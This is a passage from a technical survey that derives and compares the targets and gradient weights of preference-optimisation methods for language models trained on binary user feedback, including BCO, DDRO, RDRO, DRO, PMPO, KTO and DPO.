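In the earlier example (β = 1, with rewards of 3 and 2 on the easy prompt and 0 and −1 on the hard one), the required shifts are −2.62 for the easy prompt and +0.38 for the hard one. The optimal model gives the better answer a probability of 73% on both prompts. Suppose users rate all four answers equally often, and BCO minimizes the average loss over all ratings, with δ at the midpoint of the two groups. Training then settles at a probability of about 53% for the better answer on the easy prompt and 82% on the hard one.

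BCO still favors the better answer on both prompts, but by the wrong amount. Almost everyone likes both answers to the easy prompt, so keeping both likely lowers the classifier's loss. BCO's separate method for reweighting prompts handles good and bad outputs that come from different prompts, but it does not give each prompt its own shift.

### What an ideal classifier would learn

If the logit could take any value for any prompt and output, the cross-entropy would be lowest at log(p_good/p_bad), where p_good and p_bad are the distributions of good and bad outputs. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, show that BCO's loss at this point is

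log 4 − 2 · JS(p_good, p_bad).

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and log 2 when they don't overlap. The lowest possible BCO loss therefore ranges from 1.386, when labels carry no information, to zero. A real model's loss will usually stay above this minimum, because the model's probabilities must sum to one for every prompt and δ is shared.

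For a single prompt with a suitable shift, setting β r − δ equal to the ideal logit gives

π ∝ π_ref · (p_good/p_bad)^(1/β).

With the usual β of 0.1, BCO's target raises the ratio to the tenth power, so an answer twice as common among good outputs as among bad ones has its probability multiplied by 1,024 before normalisation. This goes far beyond imitating good outputs, but training normally stops well before the model reaches the target.

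### DDRO estimates a ratio of distributions

In *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (DDRO), Higuchi and Suzuki (2025) have the more modest goal of training the model to produce outputs with the same probabilities as p_good. Their main objection to DPO is that the Bradley-Terry model can't represent some preferences. Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 70%. To fit these preferences, the three reward differences would have to be equal. But they also sum to zero, so all three must be zero, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts 50% for every comparison.

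DDRO needs no model of how people choose, but it makes an assumption about the data. If people label outputs sampled from the reference model, then for each prompt

π_ref = P(good|x) · p_good + P(bad|x) · p_bad.

This follows exactly from the rules of probability. The assumption is that P(good|x) is the same number t for every prompt, which gives π_ref = t · p_good + (1 − t) · p_bad.

Higuchi and Suzuki want to estimate the ratio g* = p_bad/p_good. Dividing the mixture by p_good gives π_ref/p_good = t + (1 − t)g*. Now replace the unknown p_good with the model in training, and let ρ = π/π_ref, so that ρ = e^r. The model's own estimate of the ratio is

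g = (1/ρ − t)/(1 − t).

If g equals g*, the model equals p_good. To bring the two together, DDRO minimises a Bregman divergence. Choose a strictly convex function f and draw its tangent at g. The divergence is the height of the curve above that tangent at g*:

f(g*) − f(g) − f′(g)(g* − g).

It is zero only when g = g*. DDRO averages it over good outputs. The term f(g*) doesn't depend on the model, so training can ignore it. That leaves g* only in the product f′(g)g*. Because g* = p_bad/p_good, averaging this product over good outputs is the same as averaging f′(g) over bad outputs. The loss becomes

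the average of f′(g)g − f(g) over good outputs, minus the average of f′(g) over bad outputs,

and both parts are computable from unpaired data.

With f(g) = g log g − (1 + g) log(1 + g), the terms simplify to log(1 + g) for a good output and log(1 + 1/g) for a bad one. These are the cross-entropy losses of a classifier with logit log(1/g), or

r + log[(1 − t)/(1 − tρ)].

Unlike BCO, DDRO has no β and no shared shift. The correction to the log-ratio depends on ρ for the output itself.

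### Why the gradients spike

The case t = ½ is the simplest. Here g = (2 − ρ)/ρ, and the losses are

log 2 − log ρ if y is good

log 2 − log(2 − ρ) if y is bad.

For a good output, log ρ is just r, so the gradient weight is always +1 and this half of the loss is ordinary SFT. For a bad output, the derivative of −log(2 − ρ) with respect to ρ is 1/(2 − ρ), and the derivative of ρ = e^r with respect to r is ρ. Multiplying them gives a gradient weight of

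−ρ/(2 − ρ).

At the start of training, ρ is 1 and the weight is −1. The weight shrinks toward zero as a bad output becomes less likely, but it grows in magnitude as ρ approaches 2, reaching −19 at ρ = 1.9 and −199 at ρ = 1.99. Unlikelihood training has a weight of the same form, −p/(1 − p), with p in place of ρ/2.

The limit at 2 comes from the mixture assumption. If good outputs make up half of the reference model's outputs, then p_good can't be more than twice π_ref for any output. For ρ above 2, the implied probability of the output under p_bad would be negative, so the loss would contain the logarithm of a negative number.

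A neural network is not constrained to stay within this limit and can easily cross it. Doubling the probability of a 200-token answer requires raising each token's probability by only 0.35% on average. An update that makes the model slightly more fluent could push many bad outputs close to the limit, where a few of them would dominate the next update.

### The smoothing fix

Higuchi and Suzuki saw such gradient spikes in their first experiments. Their practical version applies the function S(z) = log σ(z) to each example's loss before averaging. The slope of S is σ(−z), which approaches zero for large losses, so S greatly shrinks the gradients of examples with exploding losses.

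When t = ½, the slope of S is (2 − ρ)/(4 − ρ) for a bad output, which cancels the problematic denominator, and ρ/(2 + ρ) for a good output.

| ρ | Good, original | Bad, original | Good, smoothed | Bad, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1 | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| 1.9 | +1 | −19 | +0.49 | −0.90 |
| 1.99 | +1 | −199 | +0.50 | −0.99 |

Smoothing removes the spike at ρ = 2, but it also means that good outputs no longer have constant weight. Their weight is now close to zero when the model has made them unlikely.

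The experimental support for this function is weak. Higuchi and Suzuki compared training without smoothing to training with three smoothing functions, and only the run without smoothing had spikes. But one of the three functions was −log σ(−z), whose slope approaches 1 for large losses, so it leaves the weight unbounded near ρ = 2. Something else must have prevented spikes in that run. Perhaps no bad output came close enough to the limit.

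### What the consistency theorem covers

An estimator is statistically consistent if it converges to the right answer as the data grows. The DDRO theorem bounds the expected squared difference between the trained model and p_good, averaged over good outputs, by

[2(1 − t)² / (t² m² μ)] · [4 Lip · (C_good + C_bad) + misfit].

C_good and C_bad measure how easily the model class can fit random noise in each half of the data, and they usually shrink like 1/√n. The misfit is the lowest loss any model in the class can reach, and it is zero if the class contains p_good. Lip limits how steep the loss can be, μ is the smallest curvature of f, and m is the smallest nonzero probability that p_good gives any output.

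The theorem has several conditions:

- The sets of prompts and outputs are finite, which is true for any model with a maximum length.
- The reference model is a mixture with the same t for every prompt.
- For every model in the class, the ratio g stays in a bounded interval on which the loss has a limited slope. In the logistic case this excludes models near ρ = 1/t, where the gradients explode.
- The objective has no penalty for drifting from the reference model. Higuchi and Suzuki add such a KL penalty to the full loss to limit forgetting, though they left it out of the gradient in their experiments.

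The bound is also far too loose to use for estimating how much data DDRO needs. If each token of some 200-token answer has probability ½ under p_good, then m is at most 10^−60, and dividing by m² multiplies the bound by at least 10^120.

Like DDRO, SFT on the good outputs alone converges to p_good, and it needs no assumption about t, so consistency alone is not a reason to prefer DDRO to SFT. Under DDRO's assumptions, bad outputs can help the model reach the same target with less data.

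The guarantee does not extend to the smoothed loss, as Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) point out in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*. For example, let t = ½, and take a prompt with two answers to which the reference model gives equal probability. If 60% of the good outputs are answer A, then 40% of the bad ones are. The original loss is minimized when the model gives A a probability of 60%, as intended, but the smoothed loss is minimized at 80%. If A made up two-thirds of the good outputs, the smoothed loss would drive its probability to 100%. Smoothing moves the model further from the reference model in this example, although Higuchi and Suzuki suggest that it also keeps the two close.

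### Is a constant share plausible?

A constant t means that the reference model is equally likely to satisfy people on every prompt, which is implausible for a deployed chatbot. In the example above, people like 92% of the answers to the easy prompt and 38% of those to the hard one.

A wrong t changes what the model learns. On the easy prompt, the better answer makes up 52% of good outputs. With t set to ½ and equal numbers of good and bad examples, the unsmoothed DDRO loss would have its minimum at 62% instead.

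The example also shows how much the methods' targets differ, even when their assumptions hold:

| Probability of the better answer | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% |
| Optimum of DPO's objective, β = 1 | 73% | 73% |
| BCO with one shared shift, β = 1 | 53% | 82% |
| Distribution of good outputs (DDRO's target) | 52% | 65% |

DDRO has the most conservative target because a thumbs-up carries little information when people like almost everything. A model that matches the distribution of good outputs still gives the worse answer 48% of the time in the easy case.

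The mixture assumption also requires the reference model to have produced the labelled outputs, but Higuchi and Suzuki trained Pythia and LLaMA models on versions of UltraFeedback, whose answers came from other models. DDRO still did well on most of their benchmarks. Those results can't be credited to the theorem, though, because the training violated its assumption and used the smoothed loss.

### Comparing good outputs with the reference model

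Takahashi and colleagues trace DDRO's instability to the ratio p_bad/p_good, which becomes infinite for outputs that are never good. But in the gradient, the weight on bad outputs grows without bound as the estimated ratio approaches zero, which suggests that small ratios cause the instability instead. Their method, RDRO, works in either case because it estimates p_good/π_ref, which lies between 0 and 1/t under the mixture assumption.

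In effect, RDRO trains a classifier to distinguish good outputs from outputs of the reference model, using the log-ratio r as the logit. It has no separate sample from the reference model, so it builds one by mixing good and bad outputs in the proportions t and 1 − t. The losses are

(1 + t) · log(1 + ρ) − log ρ if y is good

(1 − t) · log(1 + ρ) if y is bad.

The gradient weights are 1 − (1 + t)σ(r) for a good output and −(1 − t)σ(r) for a bad one, and neither can exceed 1 in size. The weight on a good output falls to zero at ρ = 1/t and turns negative beyond it, so the loss pulls the model back when it crosses that limit. Takahashi and colleagues prove that RDRO is consistent without any smoothing. Their bound doesn't contain the tiny probability m, but it still requires the same t for every prompt.

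*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar classifier from a different starting point. In noise-contrastive alignment (NCA), the classifier guesses whether an output came from the reference model π_ref or the optimal model π_opt, when each is equally likely to be the source. The probability that it came from π_opt is π_opt/(π_opt + π_ref), which equals σ(log π_opt − log π_ref). The right logit is therefore the log-ratio of the trained model to the reference model, and it needs no separate estimate of log Z(x) because the trained model's probabilities already sum to one. Since nobody can sample from π_opt, NCA samples from the reference model and gives more weight to high-reward outputs.

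With one good and one bad output to a prompt, the NCA loss becomes

−log σ(β r_good) − ½ [log σ(−β r_good) + log σ(−β r_bad)].

(Jung and colleagues print this loss without the minus signs inside the second part.) The good output appears in both parts, so the loss pushes its probability up when β r is below log 2 (about 0.69) and down when β r is above it. DPO depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so its loss can fall even while both outputs become less likely. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, good outputs became less likely under DPO and more likely under NCA. They suspect that this explains NCA's better results on reasoning, where the good output is often the only correct solution. On eight reasoning, coding and mathematics benchmarks, their larger model averaged 56.3 before training, 50.1 after DPO and 57.9 after NCA.

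NCA's loss for a pair is a sum of separate terms for the good and the bad output. With β = 1 it is exactly the RDRO loss for t = ½, which Takahashi and colleagues apply to unpaired data. Jung and colleagues say that NCA cannot learn from ordinary user feedback because it needs several outputs for each prompt, but this applies only to the general version, which weights each output by its reward relative to the others.

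## Can the labels be treated as rewards or as evidence of success?

BCO and DDRO turn the labels into a classification problem. Two methods from Google DeepMind start from reinforcement learning instead, and need neither the Bradley-Terry model nor prospect theory. DRO (Direct Reward Optimisation), which Richemond and colleagues proposed, treats each label as a reward, a number that the model should make large. PMPO, introduced by Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, treats it as a record of whether the output succeeded. (PMPO is short for "preference based MPO", after an older algorithm for training robots and other agents.)

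### DRO learns the term that DPO cancels

In the DPO derivation, the reward of an output equals the optimal model's log-ratio times a constant, plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. DRO writes the constant as τ and the amount as V(x), which gives

R(x, y) − V(x) = τ r(x, y).

The correct amount is V*(x) = τ log Z(x). DPO cancels it, while DRO trains a second network to predict it. For any other model and any other V, the two sides differ by a residual

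e = R(x, y) − V(x) − τ r(x, y),

and DRO minimises half its average square:

L_DRO = ½ E[(R(x, y) − V(x) − τ r(x, y))²].

The average runs over the labelled outputs, whichever model wrote them.

With thumbs data, R can be 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. When users disagree about the same output, the value that minimizes squared error is the average of their labels, so the fitted reward is in effect the probability of a thumbs-up.

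Binary rewards also give V* a simple meaning. Z(x) is the average of exp(R/τ) over the reference model's outputs. Suppose that users agree about every output and that a share t(x) of the reference model's outputs to a prompt are good. Then

V*(x) = τ log(1 − t(x) + t(x) · e^(1/τ)),

so V* measures how easy the prompt is. With τ = 1:

| Share of good outputs | V* | Target log-ratio, good output | Target log-ratio, bad output |
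|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.93 | +0.07 | −0.93 |
| 50% | 0.62 | +0.38 | −0.62 |
| 10% | 0.16 | +0.84 | −0.16 |

A thumbs-down on an easy prompt or a thumbs-up on a hard one should change the model a lot, and the other two combinations should hardly change it.

For rewards on a continuous scale, V* is much harder to find. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that if rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the constant is 0.1, a usable estimate of Z(x) takes about 10^40 samples, because rare outputs with very high rewards dominate the average. Thumbs ratings take only two values, so the share of good outputs is enough to calculate V*, although a log with one rating per prompt doesn't show even that share.

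### Why the optimum is unique

DRO trains the model and V as if they were unrelated, although the reward and the reference model fully determine the correct V. Richemond and colleagues prove that the loss is still minimised only by the correct model and the correct V. Their theorem assumes that the distribution of the labelled outputs, μ(y|x), has the same support as π_ref, meaning that both give nonzero probability to the same outputs.

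1. The loss is an average of squares, so it is never negative. At π_opt and V* every residual is zero, so this pair is a minimum.
2. Suppose another pair, π̃ and Ṽ, also has zero loss. Its residual must be zero for every output in the support of μ, and therefore for every output that the reference model can produce. Solving for the model gives π̃(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/τ) / exp(Ṽ(x)/τ).
3. The probabilities on the left sum to one, so exp(Ṽ(x)/τ) must equal Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/τ), which is Z(x). Hence Ṽ = V*, and π̃ = π_opt.

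Disagreement between users keeps the loss above zero, but it only adds a constant, so the same pair is still the unique minimum.

The third step requires the supports to match. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the data contain only the first two. Raising V above V* lowers the target log-ratios of both. The model can meet the new targets exactly by moving probability from those two answers to the third, and the loss stays at zero. The loss does not limit how much probability goes to unrated answers.

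A language model gives every possible text some probability, so the theorem describes the case of unlimited data. In a finite log with one output per prompt, a large enough value network could memorise each label by setting V(x) = R(x, y), and the model could then reach zero loss without moving from the reference model. DRO therefore depends on the value network generalising from one prompt to similar ones, which the theorem does not guarantee.

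### The gradient weight of DRO

The derivative of ½e² is e times the derivative of e. The model appears in e only through −τ r, so

∇L_DRO = −τ · (R − V − τ r) · ∇log π(y|x).

The gradient weight is τ times the residual. In practice, Richemond and colleagues divide the model's update by τ, which leaves the residual itself as the weight. (The algorithm box in their paper also drops the τ in front of r, which makes no difference at τ = 1, their default.)

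The label does not fix the sign of this weight. Take the prompt with 50% good outputs, and let V have its correct value of 0.62:

| Log-ratio r | Weight if the output is good | Weight if the output is bad |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | +2.38 | +1.38 |
| −0.62 | +1.00 | 0 |
| 0 | +0.38 | −0.62 |
| 0.38 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.62 | −1.62 |

DRO pushes a good output up until its log-ratio reaches 0.38. If training overshoots, perhaps because similar outputs also got thumbs-up, the push reverses. At a log-ratio of 1, DRO pushes the good output down as hard as it pushed bad outputs down at the start. It also pushes a bad output up if its log-ratio has fallen below its target. In KTO and BCO the push never reverses, because the label fixes its direction. DRO's weight also grows in proportion to the distance from the target, so it does not saturate.

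The same residual trains the value network, so an unexpected thumbs-up raises both the output's probability and V for that prompt. The higher V lowers the target for the next good output.

Matrenok and colleagues provide some evidence that the targets work as derived. Their method, QRPO, minimises the same squared error but replaces the reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's outputs that score no higher. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z is known exactly and V doesn't have to be learned. At a constant of 0.1, the formula gives a threshold of 0.77, and only outputs above that quantile should become more likely. In their data, the good outputs had an average quantile of about 0.91 and became more likely during training, while the bad ones averaged about 0.45 and became less likely. At constants of 0.01 and below, where the threshold is at least 0.95, both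 groups became less likely.

QRPO needs a scoring model and fresh samples from the reference model, so it cannot replace DRO on a plain click log. Matrenok and colleagues argue that training two networks jointly makes DRO less simple and less stable. They did not test this, partly because DRO has no public implementation.

### Why V(x) is more than a baseline for reducing noise

Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on outputs that it has just written. Developers subtract a baseline from the reward to make the gradient less noisy, and any baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the average gradient unchanged, because

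Σ_y π(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x) = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

Logged outputs are off-policy data, drawn from μ instead of π, so the sum Σ_y μ(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x) is generally not zero. A baseline that is too low therefore adds an upward push on every logged output, including the bad ones, and a baseline that is too high adds a downward push on all of them.

For example, suppose a prompt has two answers with rewards 1 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, each makes up half of the log, and τ = 1. With the correct V of 0.62, DRO gives the better answer a probability of 73%. With V fixed at 0, the loss is lowest at 66%, which is closer to the 50% in the log. With V fixed at 1, it is lowest at 79%.

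Richemond and colleagues bound the error in general. Let π_V be the model that training reaches with a fixed V, and let V^π(x) be the value that would fit this model best, which is the average of R − τ r over the labelled outputs. Then

|log π_V(y|x) − log π_opt(y|x)| ≤ (2/τ) · max_y |(V^π(x) − V(x)) · (1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x))|.

The right-hand side is zero if V is correct. It is also zero if μ equals π_V, which is the ordinary case where the model learns from its own outputs.

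Later theory makes the same point for a wider class of methods. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, study updates that multiply each output's gradient by its reward minus a KL penalty and a baseline. Weighting each output by the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under the model that generated it makes such updates valid on old data, but for long texts these weights vary far too much to be useful. Cao, Yuan and Xie prove that without the weights, training can stay at the optimum only if the baseline there equals V*. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses squared losses like DRO's and finds that a small excess loss bounds the error only up to an amount that depends on the baseline.

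A slightly wrong baseline can still be useful. Cao and colleagues show that lowering the baseline by δ adds δ times the SFT gradient on the logged outputs, which keeps the model near rated outputs. With this shift, their guarantee no longer requires data that cover every model the training could reach. It instead compares the trained model with any model that the data cover. The shift they analyse shrinks as the dataset grows.

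V can also be eliminated from the loss, but only with several outputs per prompt. Substituting V^π into the DRO loss leaves half the variance of R − τ r among the outputs for one prompt, and a single output has no variance. With two outputs, the variance becomes a squared difference, and replacing the difference in rewards with a preference label gives IPO, a paired method related to DPO. Richemond and colleagues also took the variance across a batch of different prompts, which amounts to sharing one V among them. That version improved on the starting model but did worse than the version with a value network.

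### PMPO maximises the probability of success

PMPO has no numerical reward. It assumes that each output has some probability P(good|x, y) of succeeding, and looks for the model with the highest overall chance of success,

P_π(good|x) = Σ_y π(y|x) · P(good|x, y).

Abdolmaleki and colleagues maximise the logarithm of this sum by expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard procedure that alternates between two easier problems. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton applied it to reinforcement learning in 1997. For any distribution q over outputs,

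log P_π(good|x) = E_q[log(π(y|x) · P(good|x, y) / q(y|x))] + KL(q ‖ π(·|x, good)),

where π(·|x, good) is the distribution of the model's successful outputs. KL divergence is never negative, so the first term on the right is a lower bound on the quantity to maximise.

The E-step makes the bound tight. It sets π to the reference model and chooses the q that makes the KL term zero. By Bayes' rule, this is

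q(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · P(good|x, y) / t(x),

where t(x) is again the share of the reference model's outputs that are good. This q is p_good, which is also DDRO's target.

The M-step holds q fixed and raises the bound by changing π. Only one part of the bound depends on the model, so the problem becomes

maximise E_q[log π(y|x)].

If the log contains labelled samples from the reference model, the outputs labelled good are samples from q, so the M-step is SFT on those outputs.

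One round of EM cannot lower the chance of success, but it may not raise it much. On the hard prompt from the earlier example, the two answers get a thumbs-up 50% and 27% of the time. One round raises the better answer's probability from 50% to 65%, but the overall chance of success only from 38% to 42%. Abdolmaleki and colleagues repeat the process in most of their experiments, updating the reference model and drawing new samples from it each time, but a fixed log of old outputs allows only one round.

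### How bad outputs enter the objective

The M-step discards the bad outputs. To use them, Abdolmaleki and colleagues rewrite the same target with the substitution P(good|x, y) = 1 − P(bad|x, y):

q(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · (1 − P(bad|x, y)) / t(x).

In words, the target is everything the reference model writes, minus the bad part. With this form of q, the M-step objective splits in two:

E_q[log π] = (1/t(x)) · (E_ref[log π] − (1 − t(x)) · E_bad[log π]).

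E_ref averages over all of the reference model's outputs and E_bad over the bad ones. Up to a constant, E_ref[log π] equals −KL(π_ref‖π). Multiplying through by t(x)/(1 − t(x)) therefore gives

−E_bad[log π] − (1/(1 − t(x))) · KL(π_ref‖π) + constant.

The multiplication changes how much each prompt counts, but not the best model for any single prompt.

So the KL penalty comes from the "1" in 1 − P(bad|x, y). Its exact weight, 1/(1 − t(x)), is different for every prompt. If half of the outputs are bad the weight is 2, and if a tenth are bad it is 10. Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace it with a single constant β, then combine the two versions of the M-step into one objective to maximise:

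J_PMPO = α · E_good[log π] − (1 − α) · E_bad[log π] − β · KL(π_ref‖π).

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The recommended starting value is ½ when good and bad labels are equally reliable. Setting α to 1 gives SFT on good outputs, with an optional penalty, and setting it to 0 trains on bad outputs alone.

### Why only the bad outputs need a penalty

The average log π over good outputs is highest when π equals p_good, because probabilities sum to one and making one good output more likely eventually makes another less likely. But log π for a bad output can fall without limit, as in the DPO paper's "unlikelihood" baseline, so the penalty has to set a limit.

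How large must β be? For a single prompt, J_PMPO is a constant plus Σ_y c(y) · log π(y|x), with

c = α · p_good + β · π_ref − (1 − α) · p_bad.

If c is positive for every output, the best model gives each output a probability proportional to c. If c is negative for any output, the objective grows without limit as that output's probability goes to zero. For an output that users always call bad, c is negative whenever β is below (1 − α)/(1 − t(x)). When β equals that value, the best model is p_good, and when β is higher, the best model stays closer to the reference model.

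This condition is stricter than the published advice. Abdolmaleki and colleagues report that stable learning from bad outputs requires β > 1 − α, which means β > 0.5 when α = ½. With the same α and half the outputs bad, the formula above requires 1. Their default for mixed training is 0.5, yet their runs worked, perhaps because they labelled the best two of four samples good and the other two bad. An output's label then depends on the other samples, so few outputs are labelled bad every time.

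That design also fixed the share of bad outputs at one half for every prompt, and a single β is exact in that case. In real logs, the share varies between prompts. In the example with an easy and a hard prompt, suppose that users rate all four answers equally often and that training averages over all good and all bad examples together. With α = ½ and β = 1, the better answer ends at 52% on the easy prompt and 81% on the hard one, almost the same as under BCO with its shared shift. With β = 0.5, c is negative for the worse hard answer, and nothing stops its probability from falling to zero. PMPO needs no estimate of V(x), but the right β still depends on the prompt's share of bad outputs.

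The direction of the KL divergence also matters. KL(π_ref‖π) is large when the model gives low probability to something the reference model often writes, so penalizing it discourages removing outputs. KL(π‖π_ref) is large when the model writes things the reference model rarely would. Completely removing an output that the reference model writes half the time adds only 0.69 nats to this second divergence, which cannot offset an unlimited gain. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) also gives a practical reason to use KL(π_ref‖π). Estimating it requires samples from the reference model, and a dataset generated by that model already contains them.

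For language models, PMPO computes the penalty one token at a time. At each position in a text from the reference model, it compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary and adds up the differences, so the penalty also acts on tokens that the text does not contain.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) later used PMPO with the divergence reversed, to keep its agent, Dreamer 4, within reasonable behaviour. Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft inside a learned simulation of the game, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, and found diamonds in 0.7% of episodes. In training, an action counts as good if its result is at least as high as a value network predicted, regardless of the size of the difference. This success is weak evidence that the reversed penalty would work on fixed logs, because Dreamer 4 generates new actions throughout training. Once a bad action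 has become rare, it seldom appears again as an example, whereas a bad output in a log returns in every pass over the data.

### A target or a constant push

Dividing the weight in DRO's gradient by τ gives (R − V) − τ r, which resembles the form of PMPO's gradient. The first term is a push that depends on the label and the prompt, and the second is a pull back towards the reference model. The pull grows with the log-ratio of that particular output, so for every positive τ the two balance at a finite target log-ratio. This target can still be far from zero. With half the outputs good and τ = 0.1, it is −9.3 for a bad output.

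In PMPO, a labelled example's weight stays the same throughout training and doesn't depend on the example's log-ratio. Before averaging, the weight is α for a good example and −(1 − α) for a bad one. Only the penalty restrains the model. It is an average over the reference model's outputs, and β sets the maximum strength of its pull on any single output.

DRO and PMPO can still produce similar log-ratios. When half the outputs are good, DRO at τ = 1 moves good outputs to a log-ratio of +0.38 and bad ones to −0.62, while PMPO with α = ½ and β = 2 moves them to +0.41 and −0.69. But lowering β from 2 to 1 reduces PMPO's target probability for bad outputs to zero, which no change in τ can do in DRO.

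## How strongly does each objective push good and bad outputs?

The table lists the gradient weights derived so far, with u = β(r − z0) and ρ = e^r. The last two columns show the weight when the output's log-ratio is far below and far above the baseline.

| Objective and label | Gradient weight | Size is at most | r far below | r far above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, good | +1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| SFT, bad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
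| DPO, good | +β σ(β r_bad − β r_good) | β | +β | 0 |
| DPO, bad | −β σ(β r_bad − β r_good) | β | 0 | −β |
| KTO, good | +λ_D β σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) | λ_D β/4 | 0 | 0 |
| KTO, bad | −λ_U β σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) | λ_U β/4 | 0 | 0 |
| BCO, good | +β σ(δ − β r) | β | +β | 0 |
| BCO, bad | −β σ(β r − δ) | β | 0 | −β |
| DDRO, good | +1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| DDRO, bad | −ρ/(2 − ρ) | no limit | 0 | −∞ |
| DDRO smoothed, good | +ρ/(2 + ρ) | ½ | 0 | +½ |
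| DDRO smoothed, bad | −ρ/(4 − ρ) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| DRO, good | 1 − V − τ r | no limit | +∞ | −∞ |
| DRO, bad | −V − τ r | no limit | +∞ | −∞ |
| PMPO, good | +α | α | +α | +α |
| PMPO, bad | −(1 − α) | 1 − α | −(1 − α) | −(1 − α) |

The DPO limits hold the other output in the pair fixed. The DDRO rows assume t = ½, which caps r at log 2 (about 0.69), so their last column gives the weight near that cap. The DRO rows use rewards of 1 and 0 and leave out the factor τ, as Richemond and colleagues do in practice. The PMPO rows leave out the KL penalty. BCO also multiplies each bad output's weight by an estimate of how many times as common its prompt is among liked outputs as among disliked ones, and the BCO rows set this factor to 1.

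DRO is the only objective in the table whose weight can change sign.

### The shapes of the curves

KTO's weight follows a bell curve centred on the baseline. With β = 0.1, the weight drops to half its peak 17.6 nats either side of the baseline. A larger β makes the curve taller and narrower, and at β = 0.5 that distance is 3.5 nats. The area under the curve is λ for any β, because it equals the full range of KTO's loss for one example, which runs from λ to 0.

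The weight changes slowly along the sides of the bell. Jindal and colleagues use the fact that the slope of the logistic curve σ(βr) changes by at most β²/(6√3) per nat. With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, this bound is about 0.001, so an error of 5 nats in the baseline changes any weight by at most 0.005, a fifth of the peak weight.

BCO's weight on a good output falls from nearly β far below the baseline to β/2 at the baseline and nearly zero far above it. Its weight on a bad output is the mirror image, rising from nearly zero to nearly β. BCO therefore pushes hardest on good outputs below the baseline and bad outputs above it. DPO's weight follows the same curve, but depends on the gap between the log-ratios of the good and bad outputs in a pair.

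Let p be the probability that the classifier gives to the recorded label. With the same baseline and λ = 1, KTO's weight (the bell) is BCO's weight (the one-sided curve) multiplied by p. This is because KTO's loss is λ(1 − p) and BCO's is −log p, and the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p. If the classifier gives a label a probability of 2%, KTO pushes 2% as hard as BCO.

Some comparisons of gradients miss this difference. For example, *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) lists KTO with a −log σ loss, which has BCO's one-sided curve. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried that loss as a variant of KTO. Accuracy fell from 53.5 to 42.5 on GSM8K (grade-school maths) and from 52.6 to 43.2 on BIG-Bench Hard, but changed by only 0.3 points on tests of general knowledge and coding. The shape of the curve can evidently matter a lot for some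 tasks, at least with that model and dataset.

DRO's weight is a straight line that crosses zero at the output's target log-ratio, and PMPO's is a constant, like that of SFT.

As a good output becomes less likely, its weight falls much faster under smoothed DDRO than under KTO. When the output's log-probability is 3 nats below the reference model's, its weight under smoothed DDRO is 7% of its starting value. Under KTO with β = 0.1, the weight falls to 7% at 40 nats below.

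### The same log-ratios under different losses

Let β = 0.1, both λ constants be 1, and all baselines be zero. Consider outputs with log-ratios of −40, 0 and +20 nats. In a 200-token answer, a log-ratio of −40 means that each token has become 18% less likely on average, and +20 means that each has become about 11% more likely.

| Log-ratio | KTO, good | KTO, bad | BCO, good | BCO, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
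| −40 | +0.0018 | −0.0018 | +0.098 | −0.0018 |
| 0 | +0.0250 | −0.0250 | +0.050 | −0.050 |
| +20 | +0.0105 | −0.0105 | +0.012 | −0.088 |

BCO and KTO differ most on examples the model gets wrong. BCO pushes a good output at −40 about 56 times as hard as KTO does. Both push a bad output at −40 about equally, and very little, because the model has already made it much less likely.

DRO differs in that it pushes each output's log-ratio towards a target. With τ = 0.1 and a prompt for which half the outputs are good, the correct V is 0.93. The weights at the three log-ratios are then +4.07, +0.07 and −1.93 for a good output, and +3.07, −0.93 and −2.93 for a bad one. The bad output at −40 gets a strong upward push because it is far below its target of −9.3.

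The DRO weights are much larger than KTO's partly because they leave out the factor τ, while KTO's include β. A fairer comparison divides each weight by the same objective's weight at a log-ratio of zero. For a good output at −40, this gives 7% for KTO, 196% for BCO, 100% for PMPO, nearly 6,000% for DRO and effectively zero for smoothed DDRO. DDRO cannot handle the bad output at +20 because that is far above its limit of 0.69.

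### Coupled and independent weights

DPO gives both outputs in a pair weights of the same size. If the good output is at −40 and the bad one at +20, both weights are about 0.0998, close to the maximum of 0.1. The next table compares this pair with three others, again with zero baselines. It shows only the sizes of the weights because all three methods push the good output up and the bad one down.

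| Log-ratios (good, bad) | DPO, each output | KTO (good, bad) | BCO (good, bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40, +20 | 0.0998 | 0.0018, 0.0105 | 0.098, 0.088 |
| 0, −60 | 0.0002 | 0.0250, 0.0002 | 0.050, 0.0002 |
| −40, −60 | 0.0119 | 0.0018, 0.0002 | 0.098, 0.0002 |
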